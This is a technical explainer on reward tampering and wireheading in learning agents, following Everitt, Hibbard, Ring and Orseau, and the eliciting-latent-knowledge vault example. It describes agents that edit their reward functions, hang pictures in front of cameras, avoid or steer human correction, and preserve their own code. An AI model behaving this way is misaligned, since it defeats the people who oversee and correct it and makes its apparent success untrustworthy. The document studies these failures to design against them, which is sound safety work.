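The property is hard to obtain for reward functions that people want to correct. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so making it uninfluenceable means settling a great deal in advance. An owner who expects to discover mistakes in the scoring program after the agent is running needs an agent that gains nothing by stopping people from fixing them.

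## Judging plans by the current reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learner at step $k$ looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t).$$

Each future state counts for whatever the reward function in place at that time will award it, so an agent that can edit the function can raise the total by editing it. *Current-reward-function optimisation* changes one subscript:

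$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k).$$

The agent still predicts future states, but it scores all of them with its current reward function, even if that function later changes.

In the ten-step vault example, editing the scoring program to return 100 for every frame brought an observed reward of 1,000, compared with 9 for guarding the diamond. Under the new objective, the agent forecasts the footage that would follow the edit and runs the unedited program on it. The thief takes the diamond, the frames show an empty pedestal, and the plan scores 0, while guarding still scores 9. The agent can still edit the program, but it no longer gains anything by doing so. It might do better if the current function were different, but its action can't affect that function, which is already in place when the agent chooses.

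The agent must be able to run the reward function on imagined states, instead of only receiving the function's output. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They prefer it to isolating or encrypting the reward function, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

### From Gödel machines to reward tampering

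Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. The program makes this comparison using its current utility function, so it can replace that function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

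But Schmidhuber's standard utility function is the expected sum of the reward inputs that the machine receives. This gives the machine a strong incentive to make the inputs large, and no reason to change the formula. He mentions environments where the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, and where the machine may delete most of its own software to repeat it faster.

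In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that don't maximise a reward input at all. They apply a utility function directly to the predicted history of actions and observations, and he called them observation-utility maximisers. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, then compared three agents that can change their own utility functions:

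- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with the utility function it will have next, so it gains by adopting one that is easy to satisfy.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if it could not modify itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and also predicts how a modification would change its later behaviour.

Only the realistic agent reliably performs well when it can modify itself. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change or preserve its utility function, so it might change it by accident.

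### An agent at odds with its later self

A current-reward-function agent's objective changes when its reward function does. In the rocks and diamonds gridworld, the agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then clear them out to make room for a diamond after the user corrects its reward function. This is an example of *time inconsistency*, in which an agent's later choices undo its earlier ones even though everything has gone as it expected. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to plan in this situation.

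A *time-inconsistency-considering* agent, or considering agent for short, predicts that its later actions will serve its later reward functions. It plans backwards, working out what it would do at the last step under each reward function that might be in place by then, and using the answer to choose its action at the step before. This is the same agent that was called realistic in 2016.

A *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent, or ignoring agent, plans as if it will choose all its later actions using its current reward function, even though at each later step it will use whatever function it has then. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had earlier used the same idea to design agents that don't resist interruption.

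The choice matters a lot in the gridworld, where the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake and the agent can reach two rocks and one diamond. A considering agent compares the following outcomes, with rewards given per step once everything is in place.

| What the agent does at first | What it later collects | Score by the initial reward function | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and the settings tiles | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
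| Passes the user, who corrects the settings | The diamond | −1 | 1 |
| Sets both settings to +1 | Everything | 1 | −1 |

It chooses the first row. Unlike an ordinary learner, it leaves the settings tiles alone, because an agent that also valued diamonds would bring one in and lower the score. It walks around the user for the same reason. This is still tampering, and the agent's true reward of −2 is lower than the ordinary learner's −1.

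Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will try to preserve their goals so that their future actions keep serving them. The same motive can affect how an agent asks for guidance. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that can predict whether its programmer will answer yes or no to "Should I do action A?" If the expected answer would change its values in a way it currently disfavours, the agent may not ask, or it may word the question to get a different answer.

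The ignoring agent assumes it will collect both rocks whichever way it goes, so it expects a reward of 2 per step on every route and takes the quickest. In the published grid, the user stands on the shortest route to the rocks. As the agent walks past, the user corrects its reward function. From then on, the agent plans with the corrected function and collects the diamond, for a true reward of 1.

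However, the agent does not seek the correction. If the user stood a few tiles off the route, the agent would have no reason to detour and would keep gathering rocks. It also has no reason to walk around a settings tile that lies in its way.

In 2016 this indifference counted as a danger, because an agent that starts with the right utility function should protect it. In rocks and diamonds, however, the initial function is wrong, and indifference allows the user to fix it. Everitt and colleagues therefore make the choice depend on whether protecting the reward function from accidents is more important than letting people change it.

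*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws the bleaker conclusion from this work that if the people who enforce an agent's goal are an obstacle to achieving it, the agent has a formally derived incentive to modify the enforcement. This is true of an agent that maximises observed reward, and a considering agent does have a motive to avoid correction. But an ignoring agent has no such incentive to modify its reward function, because in the diagram of its objective, no path leads from its action through a later reward function to the rewards it is maximising.

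### Three assumptions about the reward function

These results depend on three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the diagram. If all three hold, the only instrumental goal a considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. The ignoring agent has no instrumental goal for its reward function if just two of them, privacy and state-based reward, hold.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if other agents can read the function. Suppose a trading partner deals only with agents whose reward functions penalise cheating. An agent could then gain, even as judged by its current reward function, by adding such a penalty, because the partner would then trade with it.

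It must also be *uninformative*, meaning that someone who knows the current state and action can't predict the next state any better by looking at the reward function. In the vault, an owner who has heard that thieves are coming through the east door might correct the program to give that door more weight, and the agent could learn about the thieves from the correction. A considering agent might then tamper with the program to see how the owner reacts. An ignoring agent has no reason to do this, because it plans as if its later selves would not look at later reward functions.

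Finally, reward must be *state-based*, meaning that the current function's score for a future step must depend on the state at that step and not on the reward function in place by then. Suppose the current program instead scores each future step with whatever number the program in place at that step will return. An agent that optimises this program is formally using its current reward function, but it has the same objective as the ordinary learner and will edit the program.

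Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully satisfy these assumptions. For example, a reward function on a company's servers is hardly private if engineers inspect it and use what they find to decide whether to keep the agent running.

### Learning what the designer intended

An ignoring agent accepts corrections but can't prepare for them. Even if it knows that its owner will start rewarding diamonds tomorrow, it plans today as if rocks would count forever, and may bury the diamond under them. Everitt and colleagues also describe two designs that anticipate corrections but gain nothing by steering them. Both make learning uninfluenceable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues, so that the right reward function does not depend on the agent's actions.

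In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward $R(S_t;\Theta^R_*)$ itself. It never observes $\Theta^R_*$, so it treats everything the user provides as evidence about it. CIRL, in which a person's actions are the evidence, is one version. If $d$ stands for the user's data, $s$ for the states and $a$ for the actions, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta_*\mid s,d,a) \;\propto\; P(\theta_*)\,P(s,d\mid\theta_*,a).$$

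If such an agent scores every plan with its best current guess about the intended reward, it is an ignoring agent. Suppose it thinks the designer is as likely to want diamonds and penalise rocks as the reverse. Every object then has an expected value of zero, so no plan is worth more than any other and the agent has no reason to visit the user.

A direct learner instead scores each imagined future using what it would have learned by the end of that future. If it visits the user, it will then bring in either one diamond, for a reward of 1 per step, or two rocks, for a reward of 2 per step. The visit is therefore worth an average of 1.5 per step. In the gridworld, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as it can.

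*Value learners & wireheading* makes a similar point about a sandwich-delivery drone that has to evaluate actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. This differs from the hedonistic agent's mistake because a fixed rule, the drone's probability distribution, determines which actions and observations count as evidence about the utility function, so overwriting a file does not make its new contents right.

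But the rule has to be correct. The likelihood, $P(s,d\mid\theta_*,a)$, describes what the user would do or say under each possible intention. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the likelihood from experience, and the designer has to supply it. One proposal assumes that users act roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. But data that the agent has corrupted might not look like rational behaviour, so the agent may misread it.

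A direct learner with a wrong likelihood can also ignore a valid correction. Suppose it is 90% sure that rocks are the goal, and its user says "diamonds". If its likelihood assumes the user is right 99% of the time, it becomes about 92% sure of diamonds. If its likelihood assumes the user is right only 60% of the time, it remains about 86% sure of rocks and keeps gathering them, however reliable the user really is. If its likelihood treats corrections as pure noise, no number of corrections will change its mind. It is sensible to ignore a mistaken correction, but the agent uses the same likelihood to judge whether a correction is mistaken.

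The *counterfactual reward function* avoids having to specify this likelihood. The designer chooses a reference policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ that should have very little influence on the user. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t;\tilde\Theta^R_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state its real actions bring about and $\tilde\Theta^R_t$ is the reward function that would have been in place if it had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ from the start. Bribing or avoiding the user changes the real reward function but not this hypothetical one.

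In rocks and diamonds, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has explored the grid and learned how the user changes the settings can predict that the reward function would have come to favour diamonds under this policy. It therefore gathers the diamond, whatever its actual settings are.

The agent must be able to learn how people update the reward function, and people must update it the same way in the real and the hypothetical world. Somebody must also find a suitable reference policy. Suppose $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ leaves the mechanical arms in the vault switched off. If the owner later sees a moving arm scratch the diamond, the owner may add a penalty for scratches. The agent ignores this penalty because nobody would have added it if the arms had never moved.

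Both designs can take a lot of computation, and both leave the agent a motive to get better information, which it could seek in unwelcome ways. Everitt and colleagues suggest making such an agent ignore future changes to its learning process. It would then have no reason to resist if its owner found that the learning had gone wrong and replaced the process with a rule that returns the current reward function. The agent would keep the foresight that learning provides while tolerating correction as the ignoring agent does.

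### Learning algorithms and a 2026 implementation

In their post on incentive design, Everitt and colleagues tested a simple version on a gridworld where the reward function starts out correct but the agent can change it by pushing a word around the grid. They trained one network to estimate how many rocks would end up in the goal area and another to do the same for diamonds. The agent maximised whichever estimate the current reward function selected. An ordinary learner soon learned to tamper with the reward function and earned more observed reward. The current-reward-function agent left the word alone and did much better at collecting diamonds, though an accidental push could still have switched it to collecting rocks.

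Two networks are enough when the possible rewards are counts of rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues expect the conversion to be fairly easy for most algorithms that plan with a model of the environment, and harder for those that learn values directly from a stream of rewards.

Some standard algorithms may already favour one treatment of time inconsistency. SARSA updates its estimate of an action's value using the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates reflect changes in the agent's later behaviour, and some variants may act like considering agents. Q-learning updates using the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it, and may act like an ignoring agent. Neither algorithm is a remedy by itself, because either one will still learn that tampering increases reward if it learns from the ordinary reward stream.

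*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* turns the principle into a filter, called MCVL, for algorithms of this type. The agent learns a model of the reward function during training. When it receives a reward that this model did not predict, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both policies with its current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it led to the lower score.

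The copies need a long training run, 5,000 steps in the gridworlds, because one step barely changes behaviour. A version that compared the agent before and after each step did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value estimates and reward model already favoured the hack.

If the scores are within $\epsilon$ of the true returns, the filter rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, though nothing guarantees that $\epsilon$ is small. Each policy's score is off by at most $\epsilon$, so when the true returns of two policies differ by more than $2\epsilon$, the better policy still scores higher.

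MCVL has been tested on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. In the version of rocks and diamonds used, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10. MCVL rejected the experiences that led towards pushing rocks, and across all seven tasks it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

The agent first needs experience that contains no hacking, and in a test without such experience, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this experience in copies of the environment with the hack removed, which requires knowing what the hack is. For the robots, random behaviour was enough because it was unlikely to trigger the faults.

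A cruder method, which used no filter, did surprisingly well, matching training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The researchers froze the reward model after this initial training and trained the agent on the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. The method failed badly in a world where the agent should avoid a forbidden shortcut even when no supervisor is present. Nine of ten runs there ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent found errors in the frozen model and drove its predicted reward far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

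MCVL behaves much like a considering agent, since it predicts what it would become and rejects changes that score lower under its current values. It should therefore reject experience in which a user corrects a mistaken reward. The experiments don't test this, because the initial training already favoured the intended behaviour. However, the researchers warn that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences.

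### Why the picture still scores well

The vault's planner rates the footage it predicts with a model that engineers have already trained, rather than predicting what rating its scoring system will return in the future. It therefore already judges the future by its current criterion, but applies that criterion to footage instead of the state. In the ten-step example, hanging the picture in front of the camera scores 10 and guarding the diamond scores 9, the same as for an ordinary learner.

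Current-reward-function optimisation removes the path from the agent's action to its reward through a later reward function, but not the path through the camera.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski distinguishes between an easy and a hard problem of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The easy problem arises when an agent tries to predict and maximise the output of its reward system. Dewey's observation-utility agents solve it by using the current reward system to evaluate plans, so they gain nothing by manipulating its later output.

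In the hard problem, the designer wants the agent to satisfy a person but can't put a person inside the planner to evaluate imagined futures. The agent needs some definition of how much the person likes a plan, and Demski observes that such definitions are usually open to manipulation. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions try to solve this problem, but they work only as well as the likelihood and the reference policy they respectively depend on. *Embedded Agency* describes a general pattern in which a system manipulates whatever it treats as the true source of value.

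In Everitt's reading, the easy problem is tampering with the reward function, and the hard problem is tampering with the feedback that trains it. He did not fit observation tampering into either, and Demski's own example supports keeping it separate. Suppose engineers train a network to recognise successful bridge-building and use it to direct an agent. Both an ordinary learner and an observation-utility agent have an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The engineers can add examples of this trick labelled as failures, but they can't list every trick in advance, especially if the agent keeps learning while the network stays the same.

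In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard traced this kind of self-deception to utility functions defined on observations, and proposed defining them on the agent's model of the environment instead. This requires a model that tracks the environment's true state. In the tomato-watering world, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, the MCVL researchers prevented hacking only by scoring plans with a model that tracked which plants really had water. They could supply such a model for a small gridworld, but the vault's owner would have to find it inside the predictor.

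## Rewarding the agent's beliefs instead of its observations

Putting a picture in front of the camera works because the vault's reward depends on the frame. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes an extreme version of this trick, using an imaginary device called the *delusion box* that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program that converts the world's observation into the one the agent receives. The initial program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program.

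Ring and Orseau compared four agents:

- A *reinforcement-learning* agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- A *goal-seeking* agent tries to reach a goal quickly, and success depends only on what it observes. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
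- A *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce something easy to predict.
- A *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. It will not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and behaving honestly is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The first is larger when

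$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that can honestly earn 0.5 per step will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that can earn 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure. Exploration can push $p$ close to 1, so doing well at the task only delays the switch. Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent the switch either. Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when the change rates higher under its current utility function, would still use the box.

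They then let the environment change the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already receives the maximum reward, so the only thing it can lose is the code that keeps the box running. Under fairly mild conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. It only needs to falsify the reward, so it can keep watching for threats.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But such an agent would make a poor guard, since protecting the diamond isn't its goal and it might learn more by letting the thieves in.

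### Utility defined on a learned model

Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for agents with ordinary tasks. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first learns a model of its environment from its whole history $h$ of actions and observations. It picks the program $q$ that best explains the history, with a preference for short programs. The program has hidden internal states, and many sequences $z$ of these states may be compatible with what the agent has seen. The utility of the history is an average over them:

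$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The history must include the agent's actions. If it records that the agent programmed the box to show a diamond, the model attributes the diamond in the frame to the box, and the frame is no longer evidence about the pedestal.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch turns on or off at random every four steps and keeps its setting in between. The agent can observe the switch, and at each step it bets on the next setting. It also has a delusion box that can make its observation show either setting. An agent that scored a point whenever its bet matched its *observation* would use the box to win every bet.

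Hibbard's agent scores a point when its bet matches the switch in its model. If it watches the switch, it wins three bets out of four for certain and the fourth half the time, for an average of

$$\frac{1+1+1+\tfrac12}{4} = 0.875.$$

If it uses the box all the time, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. So it keeps watching.

The agent can learn by experimenting that the switch is separate from its observation. If it uses the box for a step or two and then turns the box off, the observation returns to its earlier value, so something outside the agent must have stored that value.

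However, using the box lowers this agent's utility only when the agent needs the information. One look after each random setting is enough to win the next three bets, so the agent could use the box on the other three steps without losing utility. Hibbard acknowledges that, similarly, an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic environment gains nothing from further observation, but he replies that our universe is not deterministic. He gives examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

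The approach depends on the agent's model being right. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard argues that an agent with such a bad model will have simpler and more serious failures than self-delusion.

### Utility that ignores the sensors

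Defining utility on the state of the world is not enough by itself, because the sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the state into two parts. The self-delusion $d$ describes how the agent's sensors distort the reward signal, and the inner state $x$ is everything else. Let $P(x,d\mid a)$ be the probability the agent gives to ending up with $x$ and $d$ if it takes action $a$. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of the action is

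$$V(a)=\sum_{x,\,d}P(x,d\mid a)\,u(x)=\sum_{x}P(x\mid a)\,u(x).$$

The agent's utility does not depend on its self-delusion, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. If the sensors can shift utility by at most $\epsilon$, then self-delusion that does not change the inner state gains the agent at most $\epsilon$.

Everitt and Hutter also show why the condition is necessary, using the utility function $u(x,d)=d(u'(x))$, where $u'$ is the undistorted reward. This is a function of the state, but it measures the sensor's output, so an agent that maximises it will make the sensor report the maximum. For the vault, a utility function computed from "what the camera shows" in the agent's model has the same flaw as one computed from the frame.

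Their main proposal is meant to spare designers from writing the utility function by hand. The agent starts with many possible utility functions and uses its rewards to learn which is right. It may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, its model of the sensor gives each reward the same probability as its beliefs about what that state is really worth. A chess program would be certain of getting a reward of 1 if it rewired its sensor, but it wouldn't be certain that the position on the board was a win, so the rule forbids the rewiring. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a falsified reward, while under most settings the rule allowed only states with working sensors.

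Nobody has to work out from the agent's internal state whether it has tampered, which is an advantage if that state is a neural network. But the candidate utility functions are still functions of the state. If one measures the sensor's output, it will match every reward the agent receives, whether or not the agent has tampered. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may start with too little probability to matter.

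### Reward from the whole history

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues examine two remedies for observation tampering. The first gives the reward function the full record of the agent's actions and observations instead of only the latest observation. If some deterministic policy (one that never acts at random) reliably does the task, the reward function can compare each of the agent's actions with what that policy would have done, and give reward only as long as they match. The agent then gets the most reward by doing the task. In the gridworld where the agent can tape fake diamonds to its view, this function would reward the agent only for going up one tile, stepping right and stopping. Any detour to the fake-diamond tile would end the reward.

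This proves that a reward function exists, but the designer must already know the policy to write that function down, and could run the policy instead. The vault's owner searches through action sequences because nobody knows which ones protect the diamond. A useful reward function has to identify success however the agent achieves it. To do that from the record alone, it would have to detect when a long series of motor commands had put a picture in front of the lens, which requires the kind of understanding the owner lacks.

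History-based reward doesn't prevent reward function tampering either, since the original function no longer determines the agent's reward once the agent has replaced it. To prevent this, history-based reward has to be combined with something like current-reward-function optimisation.

### Reward from the belief state

The second remedy, *belief-based reward*, develops Hibbard's idea. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state $B_t$, which might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is written $R(B_t;\Theta^R)$, where $\Theta^R$ again denotes the function's settings. Observations then affect reward only by changing what the agent believes.

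After the alarm, the agent gives the diamond a 50% chance of still being in the vault. If its reward is the probability it assigns to the diamond being on the pedestal, looking through a clear camera has a 51% chance of raising the reward to about 98% and otherwise lowers it to zero, for an average of 50%. With the picture in place, the reward stays at 50%, so the agent gains nothing by hanging it.

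This holds for any agent that updates its beliefs correctly. If $D$ is the event that the diamond is on the pedestal, $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after action $a$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[P(D\mid h')\,\big|\,h,a\big]=P(D\mid h,a).$$

The agent can raise the expected value of its later belief only by making the diamond safer. In the ten-step example, guarding is therefore worth 9 again. Hanging the picture is worth 0, because the agent knows the thief will come and nothing will stop him.

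The result can change if reward is not proportional to the probability. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function could reward the agent only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which gives the agent a reason to collect evidence. Suppose the function gives a reward of 1 when the probability is at least 95% and nothing otherwise. An agent at 50% benefits from looking. But an agent at 96% already has its reward, and looking brings a 4% risk of losing it, so it would do better to cover the lens unless it needs the camera to guard the diamond.

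### When the model changes

A reward function for belief states has to assume some way of encoding beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world. One model represents 90% confidence in the first state as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another represents the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. Suppose the first state is "the diamond is on its pedestal" and the reward is the first number. Under the first model, 90% confidence that the diamond is there gives a reward of 0.9. If the agent switches to the second model, the same confidence gives only 0.1, even though nothing in the vault has changed, and the agent can now get more reward by losing the diamond. Tampering could cause this switch, but so could ordinary further training.

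This is another form of time inconsistency, and the agent can treat it in either of the two ways described for changes to the reward function. A considering agent predicts that a later self with a different model will work towards something else. It may therefore try to preserve its model, which could mean resisting further training. An ignoring agent plans as if it will go on choosing actions with its current model, and scores every future by the beliefs that this model would form. It has no instrumental goal to influence its later models if three conditions hold:

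- The reward function is fixed.
- The model is private, in the sense already used for the reward function.
- The agent doesn't plan to treat its later models as evidence about the world.

An ignoring agent doesn't resist retraining, but retraining can still be unsafe. If engineers update the vault's model and the encoding shifts, the agent will pursue whatever the old reward function scores highly when applied to the new encoding. Engineers would have to check the reward function after every update.

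### Whether the reward function reads the belief correctly

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based reward solves observation tampering on two conditions. The first is that the reward function interprets the agent's belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent can game the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. They say belief states are interpretable at least in principle, because an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keeps a stable relation between world states and belief states. Even if the relation is stable, though, we may not know what it is.

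Suppose the vault agent's belief state is a few thousand numbers inside a network. One pattern among them tracks whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and another tracks whether the next frame will show a diamond. The two patterns agree in ordinary episodes, so an engineer who tests the reward function only on those episodes cannot tell which pattern it uses. If it uses the second, the agent gets full reward when the camera sees only a picture of the diamond. The agent's belief state still represents the theft, but the reward is computed from the wrong part of that state. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample has the same flaw, but here it occurs inside the network.

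A subtler error could be just as harmful. The reward function might score the right pattern correctly in every situation the engineer tested but incorrectly in some strange one, such as when the diamond is in pieces. A planner that searches through enough action sequences is likely to find such cases, because it ranks a plan with a falsely high score above one with an accurate but slightly lower score.

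### Whether the model represents the diamond at all

The second condition is that the belief state contains the fact at issue. A belief state can't hold more information than the history it summarises. If a thief enters through a blind spot and the agent's observations contain no information about the theft, even a perfect reader of the belief state can't detect it.

The model may also fail to keep information that is available to it. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the diamond only if some possible future observation depends on the diamond. Everitt and colleagues' gridworld meets this condition. The agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes, and it can clear the fakes later, so the model must store where the real diamonds are to predict what the agent will see then. Hibbard's switch is similar, since its true setting becomes visible again as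 soon as the agent turns off the box.

Now suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy that no sensor in the vault can distinguish from it. If nobody ever tests the stone, every future frame is the same whether it is diamond or glass. A model that keeps no record of the exchange then predicts just as well as one that does, and a training process that favours simple models might even select the one without the record. If a jeweller tests the stone in one episode out of a thousand and the model has to predict the result, keeping a record improves its predictions. But errors on this test make up only a small part of its total prediction error, so a model with limited capacity may not learn to avoid them.

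Everitt and colleagues suggest that if some possible histories reveal the state of the task, the reward function can encourage the agent to produce them, for example by giving reward only after an inspection. More inspections and better sensors strengthen the model's incentive to represent the diamond, but they don't show where in the network that representation is.

### Ontology identification

Hibbard recognised that because the agent learns its model, the designer can't refer to parts of the model in advance and has to describe what to look for. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) returns to an example in which the agent observes two of three on-off variables and scores a point for matching the third. It gets the third right 99% of the time if it keeps observing and 50% if it uses a delusion box. The designer's description is "the environment variable that is not observed",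 which fits exactly one variable in the learned model. In a larger model it might fit none, or thousands. For real tasks, Hibbard imagines a utility of 1 when a certain John Smith is healthy, with text and images to identify him, and assumes that some algorithm can match these to structures in the model.

*Ontology identification* means finding the part of a learned model that corresponds to a human concept. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, sets aside most other difficulties by asking how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Chemists can define diamond precisely as carbon atoms that each have bonds to four other carbon atoms, so the task doesn't depend on vague human values.

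A related article, *ontology identification*, explains why this is still hard. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. The designer knows what a program's output means because it has the same format as the webcam feed, but nothing else in the program has a known format. Even if a program simulates every atom in the world, no general rule exists for counting the diamonds from its code. The designer could ask for pictures of diamonds instead, but the agent would then take control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

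One response is to allow only models with a known format. Suppose every model must describe the world as a list of atoms, with carbon as type 6. Counting diamond is then easy, but real atoms have parts, and no allowed model can describe those parts directly. The agent's best explanation of quantum experiments is then that a giant computer, made of simple atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside that computer. The article also considers models made of explicit causes and effects, in which a designer could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Hibbard's examples use models of this kind. But a causal model can simulate another program, and the diamond would then be inside the simulation.

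New physics is an extreme case. According to the article, the problem is likely to arise much earlier, when an agent merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The two encodings of 90% confidence are the simplest example of the problem.

If the designer understands the old model, it may be possible to translate its goal into the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) tried this with an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. The paper's program looks for a translation that lets each model simulate the other, so that translating a state, moving in the other model and translating back gives the right prediction. In the best of ten runs, it matched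 the two ends with the two ends and divided the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

This method ignores labels and matches states by how they behave, so it could also detect that someone had swapped the two numbers in the 90% example, provided the two states behave differently. But de Blanc calls it ad hoc, and it needs both models written out as lists of states and is too slow for large models. Because it compares only predictions, it also has no basis for distinguishing a diamond from a copy that no sensor will ever reveal as fake.

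The translation may be simple. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. Anyone who knew which numbers stood for which points could convert the predictor's record into the person's terms by checking each point in turn. They regard ontology identification as a crucial part of eliciting latent knowledge. Because nobody can write the conversion for a trained network by hand, they try to train a reporter to do it.

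## Reading a learned predictor: the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The reporter is meant to be the interpreter that belief-based reward needs. The parts of the vault correspond to the earlier formalism as follows.

| In the vault | In the earlier formalism |
|---|---|
| The predictor's internal state | The belief state $B_t$ |
| The forecast footage | The observation $O_t$ |
| The model that rates forecast footage | A reward function that takes observations as input |
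| The planner | An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation |
| The reporter | The part of a belief-based reward $R(B_t;\Theta^R)$ that interprets beliefs |

Christiano and colleagues identify the planner with current-reward-function optimisation. The match between the predictor's internal state and a belief state is less exact, because the internal state also represents what would happen under plans that nobody has carried out, so a planner could use the reporter. If the reporter correctly gave the probability that the diamond was on its pedestal at each step, the planner would choose guarding over hanging the picture, as it would under belief-based reward.

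Christiano and colleagues also want a predictor with a reporter to forecast about as well as one without, and to need only slightly more computation to train. Otherwise developers would have a reason to leave the reporter out.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into footage. The reporter is a second output attached to the first stage. To train it, engineers collect episodes in which a weak AI operates the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI may tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People answer questions about each episode, such as whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and the engineers train the reporter to give the same answers. They hope it will still answer correctly when the plans become too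 complicated for people to follow.

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, and let $o(z)$ be the part that a person gets to see, which is the footage and the list of actions. Two reporters that could come out of this training are

$$r_{\text{direct}}(z) = T(z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{human}}(z) = H(o(z)).$$

The first is the direct translator, the function $T$ that converts the predictor's representation of the vault into a person's terms. The second is the human simulator, which uses only $o(z)$ from $z$ to work out the answer $H$ that a person would give after seeing $o(z)$.

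| Situation | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The footage shows a thief taking it | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily hangs a picture in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a picture without anyone noticing | No reliable label | No | Yes |

Training compares the reporter's answers with the labels. Both reporters are always right on the first three rows, so they have the same loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They differ only on the last row, which the engineers had to leave out because they could not label it reliably. A planner that relies on the human simulator is again judging plans by their footage.

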